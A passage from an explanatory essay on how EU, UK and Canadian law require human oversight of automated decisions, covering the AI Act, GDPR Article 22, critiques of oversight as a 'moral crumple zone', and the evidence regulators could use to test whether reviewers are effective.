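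Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus took effect on 27 July and moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, complains that the Act requires an overseer with competence, training and authority but nobody explains how to provide one. Article 14 does give some guidance, but little about staffing or workload. She mentions contractors hired to grade an AI model's answers who lost their jobs for letting AI do the grading. A company could likewise appoint an overseer who is qualified on paper but hands the work back to a machine.

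The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, so the two apply together (European Union, 2024). De Cooman asks how the Act's oversight duty affects a decision's status under Article 22 of the GDPR. If a bank gives its staff real power to override credit scores and they use it, its loan decisions may no longer be solely automated. Applicants would then have an effective reviewer but might lose the right to demand one.

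### Britain loosens the rule and debates its meaning

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and replaced it in 2025. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that, under the new Articles 22A to 22D, an organisation may make significant decisions by software alone on almost any legal basis that lets it use personal data. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them give their views, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

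The old rule prohibited most such decisions, with exceptions, while the new one allows most of them with safeguards. This can benefit people who want a loan approved in a minute rather than a week. But the safeguards largely depend on the person objecting, so they work best for decisions that the organisation can still reverse when the objection arrives.

The new articles cover decisions with no "meaningful human involvement". In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights examined a similar phrase and concluded that the mere presence of a person is not enough, according to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026). The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission, practical power and enough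 time to act on that view.

The committee set a demanding standard. In the heart-sound experiment, even physicians who had recorded their own answer first changed some correct answers after seeing the AI's. They were qualified and free to disagree, so an inspector who checked only their credentials and authority would have missed the problem. The committee also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body, but none of its recommendations is law.

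### Who takes the blame

Ben Green, a researcher on algorithms and public policy, thinks most such rules are a mistake. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that they rest on the false assumption that people can reliably catch an algorithm's errors. He argued that requiring oversight also does harm, because it lets agencies adopt faulty systems and defend them by pointing to the person who checks them. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software's developer can blame the reviewer.

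Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, calls a person in that position a "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the crew with an unfamiliar emergency, and much of the public discussion was about the pilots' mistakes.

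The evidence from coding agents and heart sounds supports Green's claim that many reviewers do poorly, though the hotline screeners are a partial exception. Green's claim about blame is strongest inside organisations. Data protection law can hold the organisation liable, as the Uber fine shows, but it doesn't stop a manager from disciplining the employee who clicked "approve".

Defenders of human oversight reply that a regulator can test whether it is real. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in 2026. The Dutch data protection authority published guidance in July 2025 that, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Netherlands*, requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. An inspector could ask for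 four kinds of evidence.

1. Authority: records showing that reviewers have refused the system's output without needing special permission or suffering for it.
2. Time: the number of cases each reviewer handles. Someone who decides 300 cases in a day of seven and a half hours has 90 seconds for each.
3. Information: proof that reviewers can open the original evidence, and that they do.
4. Overrides: how often reviewers reject the output, and whether they reject wrong outputs more often than right ones.

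The last of these is the most informative and the easiest to misuse, since a reviewer who stops cases at random can also have a high override rate. High agreement is just as ambiguous. IRCC monitors whether its officers and its tools reach the same eligibility findings, but agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the officers decide without seeing the tools' result. Planting errors would help, since the inspector would know which answers are wrong.

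This reply answers Green only if someone collects the evidence before relying on the reviewer. He similarly proposes that an agency should have to show that its form of oversight works before it adopts a system, and that the public should be able to review the agency's case. The two sides differ mainly over what to do in the meantime, when a law requires a human reviewer but nobody has tested her. Green has the better default for irreversible decisions, because an agency that discovers after a year that its reviewers catch nothing can't undo that year's decisions. The evidence can also protect the reviewer, since it's much harder to blame her for missing something on page 40 if the records show 90 seconds per case.

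### Does the duty grow as decisions get harder to undo?

Only Canada's directive makes the human role in an individual decision depend, even in part, on how reversible the effects are.

| Law | Role of reversibility | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | One question in a score for the whole system | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| GDPR, Article 22 | None stated; the decision must be significant | Make the decision, or intervene on request where a contract or consent permits automation |
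| EU AI Act | One of eleven criteria for adding high-risk uses | Be able to override or stop the system |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | None stated; the decision must be significant | Intervene on request |

Suppose an agency's software wrongly ends a family's housing benefit. Their landlord will evict them in four weeks, but an appeal takes eight. In Canada, a person would have to make the decision only if the system as a whole had scored above 50%. The score would be the same for this family as for a tenant with a year's savings, who could wait for the appeal. In Britain, the agency could let the software decide, and the family could ask for a person to review the case.

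Elsewhere in Europe, Article 22 would forbid the software to decide alone unless a law authorised it. A law may well do so for a public benefit, and the safeguards would then depend on that law. Under the AI Act, someone would have to be able to override the system, but nobody would have to read this family's file before the payments stopped. None of the four laws itself requires the agency to keep paying the benefit until a person has reviewed the case. Continuing the payments would keep the decision reversible and cost about two months' rent.
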